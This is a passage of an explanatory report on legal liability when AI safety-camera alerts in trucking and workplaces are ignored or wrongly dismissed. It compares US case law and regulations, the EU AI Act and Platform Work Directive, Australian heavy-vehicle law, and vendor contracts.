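To measure how much a warning helps, researchers need to compare crashes per mile for vehicles with and without it. NTSB's Virginia report cites one such comparison, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Trucks with a forward collision warning had 22% fewer rear-end crashes per mile, and trucks that also braked automatically had 41% fewer. Some of the difference between these two reductions may come from drivers who did not respond to the warning in time, but companies that buy automatic braking may also have safer drivers or easier routes.

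## What the law asks of employers, drivers and vendors

The NTSB can name the probable cause of a crash, but American law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so judges and juries have to decide for themselves who had a duty, who broke it and whether the breach caused the injury. Regulators can act before anyone gets hurt, but most of the rules they enforce are older than AI cameras and do not mention alerts. Lawyers therefore have to argue about how general duties apply to, for example, a fatigue alarm that nobody answered.

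### Fatigue rules for American trucks

The main federal rule on fatigue is section 392.3 of eCFR's *Title 49*, the government's online edition of its transport regulations. It forbids drivers to operate a commercial vehicle when they are too tired to do so safely, and forbids companies to "require or permit" them to do so. The rule covers drivers whose alertness is likely to become impaired, so a company can break it by sending out someone who is still awake but has hardly slept. In a grave emergency, where stopping would be more dangerous, a driver may continue to the nearest safe place.

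Section 392.1 requires supervisors and dispatchers to know and follow these rules too. Section 392.6 bars schedules that a driver could meet only by speeding. No matching section bars schedules that leave no time for an unplanned nap, but a company that held a driver to such a schedule after a fatigue alert could still break the fatigue rule.

FMCSA's long-standing guidance on driving hours treats a company as permitting violations if it lacks management systems that prevent them. If the same reading applies to fatigue, a company would have a weak defence if it argued that it did not "permit" tired driving because nobody was watching the alerts at night.

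It is harder to say how much a single alert proves, because the same camera's alerts can be correct half the time in one fleet and almost never in a safer one. The regulation does not specify what probability of impairment is too high. A dispatcher who ignores an alert that a reviewer has confirmed is in a much weaker legal position than one who ignores an unreviewed alert from a camera that is nearly always wrong.

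The statute quoted in FMCSA's *§392.3 Ill or fatigued operator* (2020) bars employers from dismissing, disciplining or cutting the pay of a driver who refuses to drive when doing so would break a federal safety rule. The driver can complain to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, and a stored fatigue event would help to show that continuing to drive would have broken the rule. But the statute does not require employers to pay for miles not driven, so a driver paid by the mile still loses money by resting.

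Drivers can also sue. According to FreightWaves' *$75 million jury award for driver “meant to send message”*, Texas driver Lauro Lozano alleged that his boss had pressed him to alter his logbook so he could take an 1,800-mile trip. The jury awarded him $5 million in compensation and $75 million in punitive damages.

Most of the federal rules apply only to vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more in interstate commerce, so they might not cover the drowsy van driver in the first example. Her employer would still be liable for any ordinary negligence if she hit someone.

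### Forklifts and building sites

American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, but no federal rule requires a proximity alarm on a forklift. To prove a breach of the general duty, OSHA normally has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a workable remedy existed. A year of alarm logs from one warehouse crossing could show that the employer recognised the hazard, and a mirror or a barrier might be a workable remedy.

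OSHA's forklift standard requires employers to train operators and evaluate them at least every three years. Employers must also retrain any operator who is seen driving unsafely or has a near miss. OSHA wrote the standard before warehouses had AI cameras, so it is unclear whether a near miss that only software detected counts. It would be hard to argue that nobody saw the near miss once a safety manager has watched the clip.

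On construction sites, an earthmoving machine with a blocked rear view may reverse only if it has an alarm that people can hear above the noise, or if someone signals that the way is clear. Such an alarm meets this rule even if everyone on the site has stopped noticing it. The general duty might require more, particularly if the contractor has recorded repeated close calls.

In most states, a warehouse worker injured by a forklift cannot sue the employer for negligence. Workers' compensation insurance pays instead, whoever was at fault. The worker can usually still sue other companies, including the maker of the forklift or its alarm. A building labourer hit by another subcontractor's machine can sue that subcontractor. The employer's alarm logs may therefore matter most in a lawsuit between the worker and another company.

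### The Werner decision

Motorists and passengers from outside the company can sue it, and they often claim that it trained or supervised its driver badly. Chief Justice Blacklock explained when such a claim fails in his June 2025 opinion for the Texas Supreme Court in *Werner Enterprises, Inc. and Shiraz A. Ali v. Jennifer Blake*.

In December 2014, Trey Salinas lost control of a pickup on an icy interstate near Odessa. The pickup slid across the median and hit an oncoming Werner truck about two seconds later. One child died, another was left quadriplegic, and their brother and mother had brain injuries. The truck's driver, Shiraz Ali, was a trainee whose trainer was in the sleeper berth. Ali was driving about 50 miles an hour when he braked, which was below the limit, but emergency crews thought 10 to 15 was the fastest they could safely drive.

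The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Werner employees other than Ali, 14% to Ali and 16% to Salinas, the other driver. It awarded the family about $89.7 million. An appeals court upheld the verdict, noting that Werner had sent an inexperienced driver who had scored low on a recent driving test into a storm, with a time-sensitive load and no access to weather updates.

All eight justices who took part in the Supreme Court's decision agreed to reverse the judgment. Five of them ended the case in Werner's favour, while the other three wanted a new trial. In Texas, negligence is a legal cause of an injury only if it passes three tests:

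1. The injury would not have happened without it.
2. It was a substantial factor in bringing the injury about.
3. A careful person could have foreseen an injury of that kind.

Blacklock assumed that Ali had driven negligently and that the case passed the first test, but held that it failed the second. Ali's speed had only put the truck where the pickup happened to cross. The vehicles would also have missed each other if he had driven much faster.

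Because Ali's driving had not legally caused the crash, the claims against Werner failed as well, however badly it had prepared him. A negligent hiring claim in Texas requires a negligent act by the employer and another by the driver, and both must have legally caused the injury. Blacklock applied the same test to training and supervision, without deciding whether Texas recognises those as separate claims.

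Justice Bland, dissenting in part in *Werner*, would have ordered a new trial. Werner's own expert said a truck going 15 miles an hour would have stopped before the crash. On the same road that day, another car had crossed the median and hit a truck moving at about five miles an hour, and the car's driver was unhurt. Bland thought a jury could reasonably find that Ali's speed had made the injuries worse, but could not reasonably blame him more than Salinas.

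On the majority's reasoning, Werner would still have won if Ali's truck had raised 40 speeding alerts that month and nobody at Werner had opened them. But if a driver fell asleep, drifted off the road and hit a parked car, the driver's conduct would clearly have caused the crash, so the jury would have to consider whether the company's conduct did too.

A third case is harder, in which a company ignores 20 alerts about close following and the driver then falls asleep and crashes. The driver's negligence caused the crash, but the company's failure to talk to the driver about following distance may have had nothing to do with it. In the Highland crash, too, the recorded events did not match the cause. A plaintiff would have to show that a manager who dealt with the alerts would also have discovered the fatigue or taken the driver off the road.

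*Werner* is a decision under Texas law on unusual facts. Hanson Bridgett's *The Texas Supreme Court Detours the Trucking Industry* points out that a small change in those facts, such as a narrower median, might have left the company liable.

### How an ignored alert reaches a jury

After a serious crash, the injured person's lawyer can demand the company's records before trial. Doug Marcello, who defends trucking companies, said in Trucknews' *Ignoring telematics data could expose fleets to nuclear verdicts* that lawyers routinely ask for months of driving-hours logs, driver files, speed data and telematics alerts. They then look for times when the company did not follow its own procedures.

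A claim of negligent supervision usually requires showing that the employer knew, or should have known, that a driver was dangerous and did too little about it. Alerts can show that the employer knew. Arnold & Itkin, a law firm that sues trucking companies, argues that a company whose data shows a driver repeatedly following too closely knows that a rear-end crash is coming. The lack of a coaching record can then show that the company did nothing. On a system like Samsara's, which gives each event a status, an event still marked "needs coaching" after three months is evidence of both the company's knowledge and its failure to act.

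The company can challenge the alerts by showing how many were false, or that the vendor had lowered the threshold the month before. This defence works only if someone has kept the figures, and a company that never opened its alerts won't have them.

In some states the jury may never see this evidence. Heavy Duty Trucking describes the Admission Rule, under which an employer that accepts responsibility for its driver's conduct can keep evidence about its hiring, training and supervision out of the trial. A newsletter from CAB (2020), a trucking-data company, quotes Oklahoma's highest court as reasoning that the employer already has to pay for the driver's negligence, so a separate claim for bad hiring adds nothing. The trial court in *Werner* did not apply the rule, and the Texas Supreme Court left the question open. For newer cases, a 2021 Texas statute lets an employer that makes this admission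 keep much of the evidence out of the first stage of a trial.

Judgments about ignored camera alerts are hard to find. The closest ones concern older kinds of warning.

| Case or report | What the company had in front of it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Jezek*, federal court in Texas | Speeding and close following at a previous job | Judge let the gross-negligence claim go to a jury |
| *Deleo*, Colorado, 2025 | At least nine licence suspensions or revocations | Judge let the plaintiff seek punitive damages |
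| FTS, Texas | Three traffic violations, against company hiring policy | Jury awarded $101 million; courts cut it and then threw it out |
| Flooring company, unnamed case | Speed monitors that it did not enforce | $26 million verdict, according to Marcello |

*Jozey Jezek v. R.E. Garrison Trucking, Inc*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, arose after a truck hit a pickup from behind. According to Girards Law Firm, the plaintiff alleged that the company hired a driver who had "yellow flags" for speeding and close following. Both sides agreed that he received only the standard training for new drivers. A camera that flags the same two behaviours every week would give a company more recent warning than a previous employer's file.

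*Deleo*, summarised in Barclay Damon's *Transportation Annual Year in Review* (2026), involved an employer that let a man who had lost his licence nine times drive a tractor-trailer. An article in National Law Review describes another ruling, from the era of paper logbooks, that a jury could punish a company for failing to monitor a driver's hours. None of these courts had to decide how many alerts amount to reckless disregard. Alerts are less reliable evidence than lost licences, which are official findings about a driver, because eight out of nine alerts might be false alarms.

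The FTS case shows that an award can be overturned even when the company broke its own rule. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the company had hired a driver its own policy should have excluded, and that he tested positive for drugs after the crash.

Marcello's example comes closest to a verdict about ignored telematics, but it is also the least reliable. A driver for a company with four trucks drifted off the road at about 2 a.m. and hit a man who had stopped on the shoulder. The man received no medical treatment. Marcello attributed the verdict to the unenforced speed monitors, but he was speaking at a camera vendor's conference, and juries seldom explain their verdicts. Drifting off the road at that hour also sounds more like fatigue than speeding. The speed data may have turned the jury against the company even if speed had little to do with the crash.

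### Whether cameras raise liability

Improv Learning's *You Installed the Cameras. Congratulations* makes the common claim that installing cameras raises an employer's liability. The company, which sells driver training, argues that once an alert reaches the dashboard, the employer can no longer say that it did not know. The argument is correct for one kind of case but leaves out the others.

Video can also help companies defeat claims. In Franklin & Prokopik's *Managing Dashboard Camera Systems (“Dash Cams”)* (2018), a lawyer who defends transport companies described several fatal crashes in which his clients paid nothing because of a clip. He thought they would otherwise have paid at least $500,000 to $1 million. In another case, the clip proved that his client's driver had hit a car from behind, but also showed how slight the bump was. The plaintiff claimed $150,000 in medical costs, and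 the jury awarded nothing. In FreightWaves' *Fleet liability playbook shifts from defense to proof*, Charles Kriete, who runs the telematics vendor Zonar, described a simpler use, in which video shows who was at fault when a car reverses into a customer's van at a red light and the car's driver tells the police that the van hit him.

Whether video saves a company money depends on what the company does with its alerts. In this invented example, a fleet faces 20 claims a year, an ordinary claim costs $100,000, and the fleet uses video to defeat six claims. One of the remaining claims involves a driver with a long record of alerts, and it costs $1 million if the company ignored them.

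| | No cameras | Cameras, alerts ignored | Cameras, alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that video defeats | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary claims | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| Claims made worse by ignored alerts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yearly cost | $2.0 million | $2.3 million | $1.4 million |

In this example, which assumes that cameras prevent no crashes, even a company that ignores its alerts saves money unless the worst claim costs more than $700,000. But a small company may care less about the average outcome than about a single verdict that would put it out of business.

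Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Study Examines the Scale and Causes of Growing Trucking Litigation Awards* (2025) covers six years of lawsuits analysed by the trucking industry's research institute. Employer negligence of some kind appeared in 15.2% of cases. Cases about fatigue, phone use and driving hours were rare, but their awards were the most likely to reach $10 million. Driver-facing cameras can detect fatigue and phone use, while breaches of the driving-hours rules show up in logbooks. The study did not compare companies with and without cameras, so it can't show whether cameras raised or lowered the awards.

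The defence lawyer was also wary of driver-facing cameras in freight trucks. He had seen crashes that seemed clearly the other driver's fault until the driver-facing camera showed his client's driver texting. He thought these cameras hurt freight companies in court more often than they help, though he favoured them for buses. A company that followed this legal advice for its trucks would also lose the only camera that can detect closed eyes.

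A company also takes a legal risk if it chooses not to monitor its drivers for fatigue. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned them about. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Cab cameras are common in trucking and some insurers require them, according to Hanson Bridgett. A plaintiff could use the same argument against a company without fatigue detection. It would be harder to win than the argument about radios, because weather reports are more reliable than fatigue alerts with a false-alarm rate of 98%.

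Companies also have to decide how long to keep clips. The defence lawyer advised deleting coaching clips once the supervisor has used them, so that a plaintiff can't play a compilation of the driver's worst moments. He recommended keeping crash clips until a year after the deadline for lawsuits. Early deletion is lawful if no lawsuit is expected, but it destroys the history a supervisor needs to notice a pattern. A company could delete the video and keep a one-line record of each event, with the date, the behaviour and what the supervisor did, which would also be its best evidence of coaching.

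He also foresaw that a manager might have to explain to a jury why she overruled software that predicts crashes. Suppose the software names a ten-year veteran with a clean record as the driver most likely to crash, she keeps him on, and he then kills three people. Her decision would be easier to explain if she had written down her reasons at the time and knew how many of the drivers the software rated high-risk last year had never crashed.

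### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider (usually the vendor) and the deployer (here, the employer). The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. One high-risk category, in Annex III, covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, to assign tasks based on behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion, dismissal and working terms.

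A driver score fits this description closely. A camera that stores events for coaching most likely fits it too. An alarm that only wakes the driver and keeps no record probably does not, because nobody uses it to evaluate anyone. The Act has an exception for systems that do minor preparatory work without much influence on a decision, but the exception does not cover profiling, which includes automated assessment of someone's reliability or performance at work. A vendor would therefore struggle to use it for a score.

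The Act also bans most software that infers workers' emotions. Its preamble classifies fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and gives systems that detect tired professional drivers as an example. A vendor that added a detector for anger would have to rely on the ban's safety exception.

Article 14 tells providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

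- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the employer to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The employer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system on them.

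The requirement for "authority" could change how companies staff the night shift. A security guard who reads a script to a tired driver but can't cancel a delivery would be a doubtful choice for oversight. A dispatcher has the authority but may lack the support if also dealing with ten late trucks.

Vendors will also have to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions, along with the measure they used. For buyers of fatigue cameras, the most useful measure is predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, because overall accuracy can be high even when nearly every alert is false.

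None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the regulation delays the rules for AI used in employment. The Annex III rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Leaseurope, a leasing-industry group, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. As first adopted, the Act also exempted systems already on the market unless their design later changed significantly, so a camera that a company buys in 2026 may not be subject to these duties for some time.

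Forklifts and construction machines come under a different law. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the amendment stops the AI Act from applying directly to products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation and lets the Commission add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules instead. Those rules would probably cover an automatic brake on a forklift. Software that ranks forklift operators by their near misses would still seem to count as an employment system under the AI Act.

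### Drivers who work through platforms

Couriers and drivers who get their work through an app have stronger rights under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand an explanation of any decision an automated system made or supported, and written reasons for the most serious ones. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing.

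The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, let those people override decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. Platforms may not monitor workers in ways that put undue pressure on them or endanger their health. A platform with a rule that cuts off couriers after three distraction events would therefore need a person to make each decision, and it could not lawfully dismiss a reviewer for often siding with couriers.

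The directive gives the right to a review to the worker, whereas Amazon's appeals portal in the United States was for the delivery company. None of the directive's protections described here apply to a driver employed by an ordinary haulage company, even if the camera is the same. Europe's data protection law gives all workers a narrower right to contest serious decisions made by a machine alone. An employer can avoid this by having a manager make a real decision, though just clicking "approve" may not count.

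### Australia's primary duty

Under Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law, every party in the "chain of responsibility" must ensure the safety of its transport activities so far as is reasonably practicable. The chain includes employers, operators, schedulers, and the businesses that send, load and receive the goods. A party can breach this primary duty by running an unsafe system even if nobody gets hurt, and it can't transfer the duty to someone else by contract.

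Whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable depends on how likely and serious the harm is, what the party knows or ought to know, and what the measure costs. A fatigue camera affects nearly all of these factors. It alerts the company to the danger, and once the company has paid for the camera, phoning the driver costs very little. The regulator's sample procedures for fatigue alerts are not binding, but a company that had cameras and no procedure of its own would have trouble explaining why it had none.

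Executives have a separate duty of due diligence. They must take reasonable steps to understand the company's hazards, provide the resources to control them, and make sure the company has a process for receiving hazard information and responding to it in time. They must also check that people use the process. A director who buys cameras for 200 trucks without asking who answers the alerts overnight could be in breach. A court can convict an executive even if nobody has prosecuted the company.

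Drivers must not drive while impaired by fatigue, even if a dispatcher tells them to. The law does not apply in Western Australia or the Northern Territory. It covers only vehicles over 4.5 tonnes, and its main fatigue rules start at 12 tonnes. Van drivers rely on general workplace safety law, as they do in the United States.

Vendors are not on the list of parties. A monitoring centre that only reviews clips is probably outside the chain, although its mistakes can make everyone else's precautions ineffective. It could become part of the chain if it began to direct drivers or set their schedules.

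### Vendors' contracts and defective products

A vendor often promises less in its contract than in its advertisements. Business software contracts commonly disclaim any guarantee that the service will detect every event, make the customer responsible for safety decisions, and limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, a company that pays $100 a month for each of 100 trucks could recover at most $120,000 from the vendor, even if a missed alert led to a $5 million judgment against the company.

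Employers should therefore compare the contract with the sales material before they sign. If a salesperson promises 95% precision or a phone call "within minutes", the buyer can ask for that promise in the contract, with a refund or a right to cancel if the vendor breaks it. The contract should also cover notice of threshold changes, access to rejected clips, and how long the vendor keeps them. Samsara warns employers never to dismiss anyone on the score alone, so an employer that does so can hardly blame the vendor.

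These limits bind the employer that signed them but not an injured motorist, who can sue the vendor directly, although winning may be difficult. In the United States, people who sue over a defective product usually allege a fault in manufacture, a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. If a fatigue camera fails at night when drivers wear glasses, for example, a plaintiff might argue that its design is dangerous or that the vendor should have warned buyers about the problem. Courts still disagree about when software counts as a product.

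Blacklock noted in *Werner* that a claim about a vehicle's design would need a different causation analysis from the one he used for the two drivers. ATRI's study also found that plaintiffs' lawyers had taken a new interest in suing manufacturers. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had reached for a dropped phone. The verdict does not bind other courts, but it shows that a driver's obvious mistake doesn't always clear the company that made the technology.

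The EU has made such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this too difficult to prove, a court can sometimes presume it. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude this liability. Companies cannot claim under the directive, so an employer that wants its money back from the vendor still depends on their contract.

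### A fatigue alert that the reviewer dismissed

At 2:10 a.m., a camera in a 20-tonne truck detects that the driver's eyes have closed. The alarm sounds and he wakes. A reviewer at the vendor's centre watches the clip, decides that he was squinting and dismisses the alert. The dispatcher, who is instructed to phone after every confirmed alert, therefore never sees it. The driver continues, falls asleep at 2:50 and hits a car stopped in traffic, injuring the woman inside.

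| | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Broke the federal fatigue rule; negligent | National traffic and injury law | Drove while impaired by fatigue |
| Employer | Pays for the driver's negligence; perhaps also its own | National injury and workplace safety law; AI Act from December 2027 | Primary duty, if its system was unsafe |
| Dispatcher | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing, unless he also set an unsafe schedule |
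| Executives | Rarely liable in person | Depends on the country | Due diligence, if nobody checked the system |
| Vendor | Perhaps negligent review | Perhaps negligent review; product liability uncertain | Probably outside the chain; perhaps negligent review |

The driver is the easiest person to blame, because he heard the alarm and the law everywhere expects a tired driver to stop. He risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that partly belongs to others, because the crash file will include footage of his closed eyes but may not include the reviewer's decision. His defence is stronger if the same camera had given him a hundred false alarms that year, but that would probably only reduce his blame.

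In the United States, the dispatcher's ignorance hardly affects whether the injured woman gets compensation, because an employer has to pay for its driver's negligence at work even if no one in the office did anything wrong. His ignorance does matter to any claim that the company itself was negligent and to punitive damages, where one mistake by an outside reviewer is weak evidence of reckless management.

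A pattern of mistakes is different because a company can foresee it. If 100 trucks are each driven 2,000 hours a year, with the same rate of fatigue as the safer fleet in the earlier example, the camera would detect about 234 real episodes a year. A reviewer who recognises 95% of them would wrongly dismiss about 12. The company could have told drivers to phone in after every alarm, without waiting for the reviewer. In Australia, the lack of such a cheap backup might itself breach the primary duty. European workplace law similarly leaves the employer responsible for safety when it brings in outside specialists.

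Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, it will be unclear whether the vendor's reviewer counts as the human overseer that Article 26 requires. He may have the training, but he has no authority to stop the truck. If he doesn't count, the employer has assigned oversight to its own dispatcher while letting the vendor decide what the dispatcher sees. The Act provides for fines but not compensation, though a breach might help the injured woman prove fault under national law.

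Many American courts recognise that a company that takes on a safety task for a customer can be liable to third parties if it does the task carelessly and someone is hurt because the customer relied on it. Reviewing fatigue clips looks like such a task. The vendor would argue that the driver already knew he was tired. That argument would be much weaker if the alarm sounded only after a reviewer confirmed the fatigue, because the reviewer's mistake would then have prevented the only warning.

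The woman would also have to show that a correct review would have prevented the crash. In the earlier example, the dispatcher's call reaches the driver after about six minutes and the truck is parked after 20. Here the driver had 40 minutes, so a call might well have prevented the crash. If he had fallen asleep again after five minutes, the reviewer's mistake would have made no difference.

Product liability might depend on whether a person or software dismissed the clip. The camera worked and a person made the error, which looks like a careless service rather than a defective product. If a second AI model had dismissed the clip, the woman could argue that the software was defective. The EU's directive also covers some digital services that a product needs in order to work, but courts have yet to decide whether human review is one of them. A vendor that replaces its reviewers with software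 may therefore take on more liability, even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose an American jury sets the damages at $5 million and assigns 50% of the blame to the driver, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the employer. The employer also has to pay the driver's share, so if neither company has to cover the other's share, the employer pays $3.5 million and the vendor pays $1.5 million. Some states would let the woman collect the whole sum from either company. The $120,000 limit in the vendor's contract would not reduce what the vendor owes her, but it could stop the employer from recovering more than that from the vendor.

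All of this depends on somebody being able to find the dismissed clip. If the vendor deletes dismissed clips after a week and the woman's lawyer writes to the vendor after a month, the record might show no warning before the driver fell asleep.
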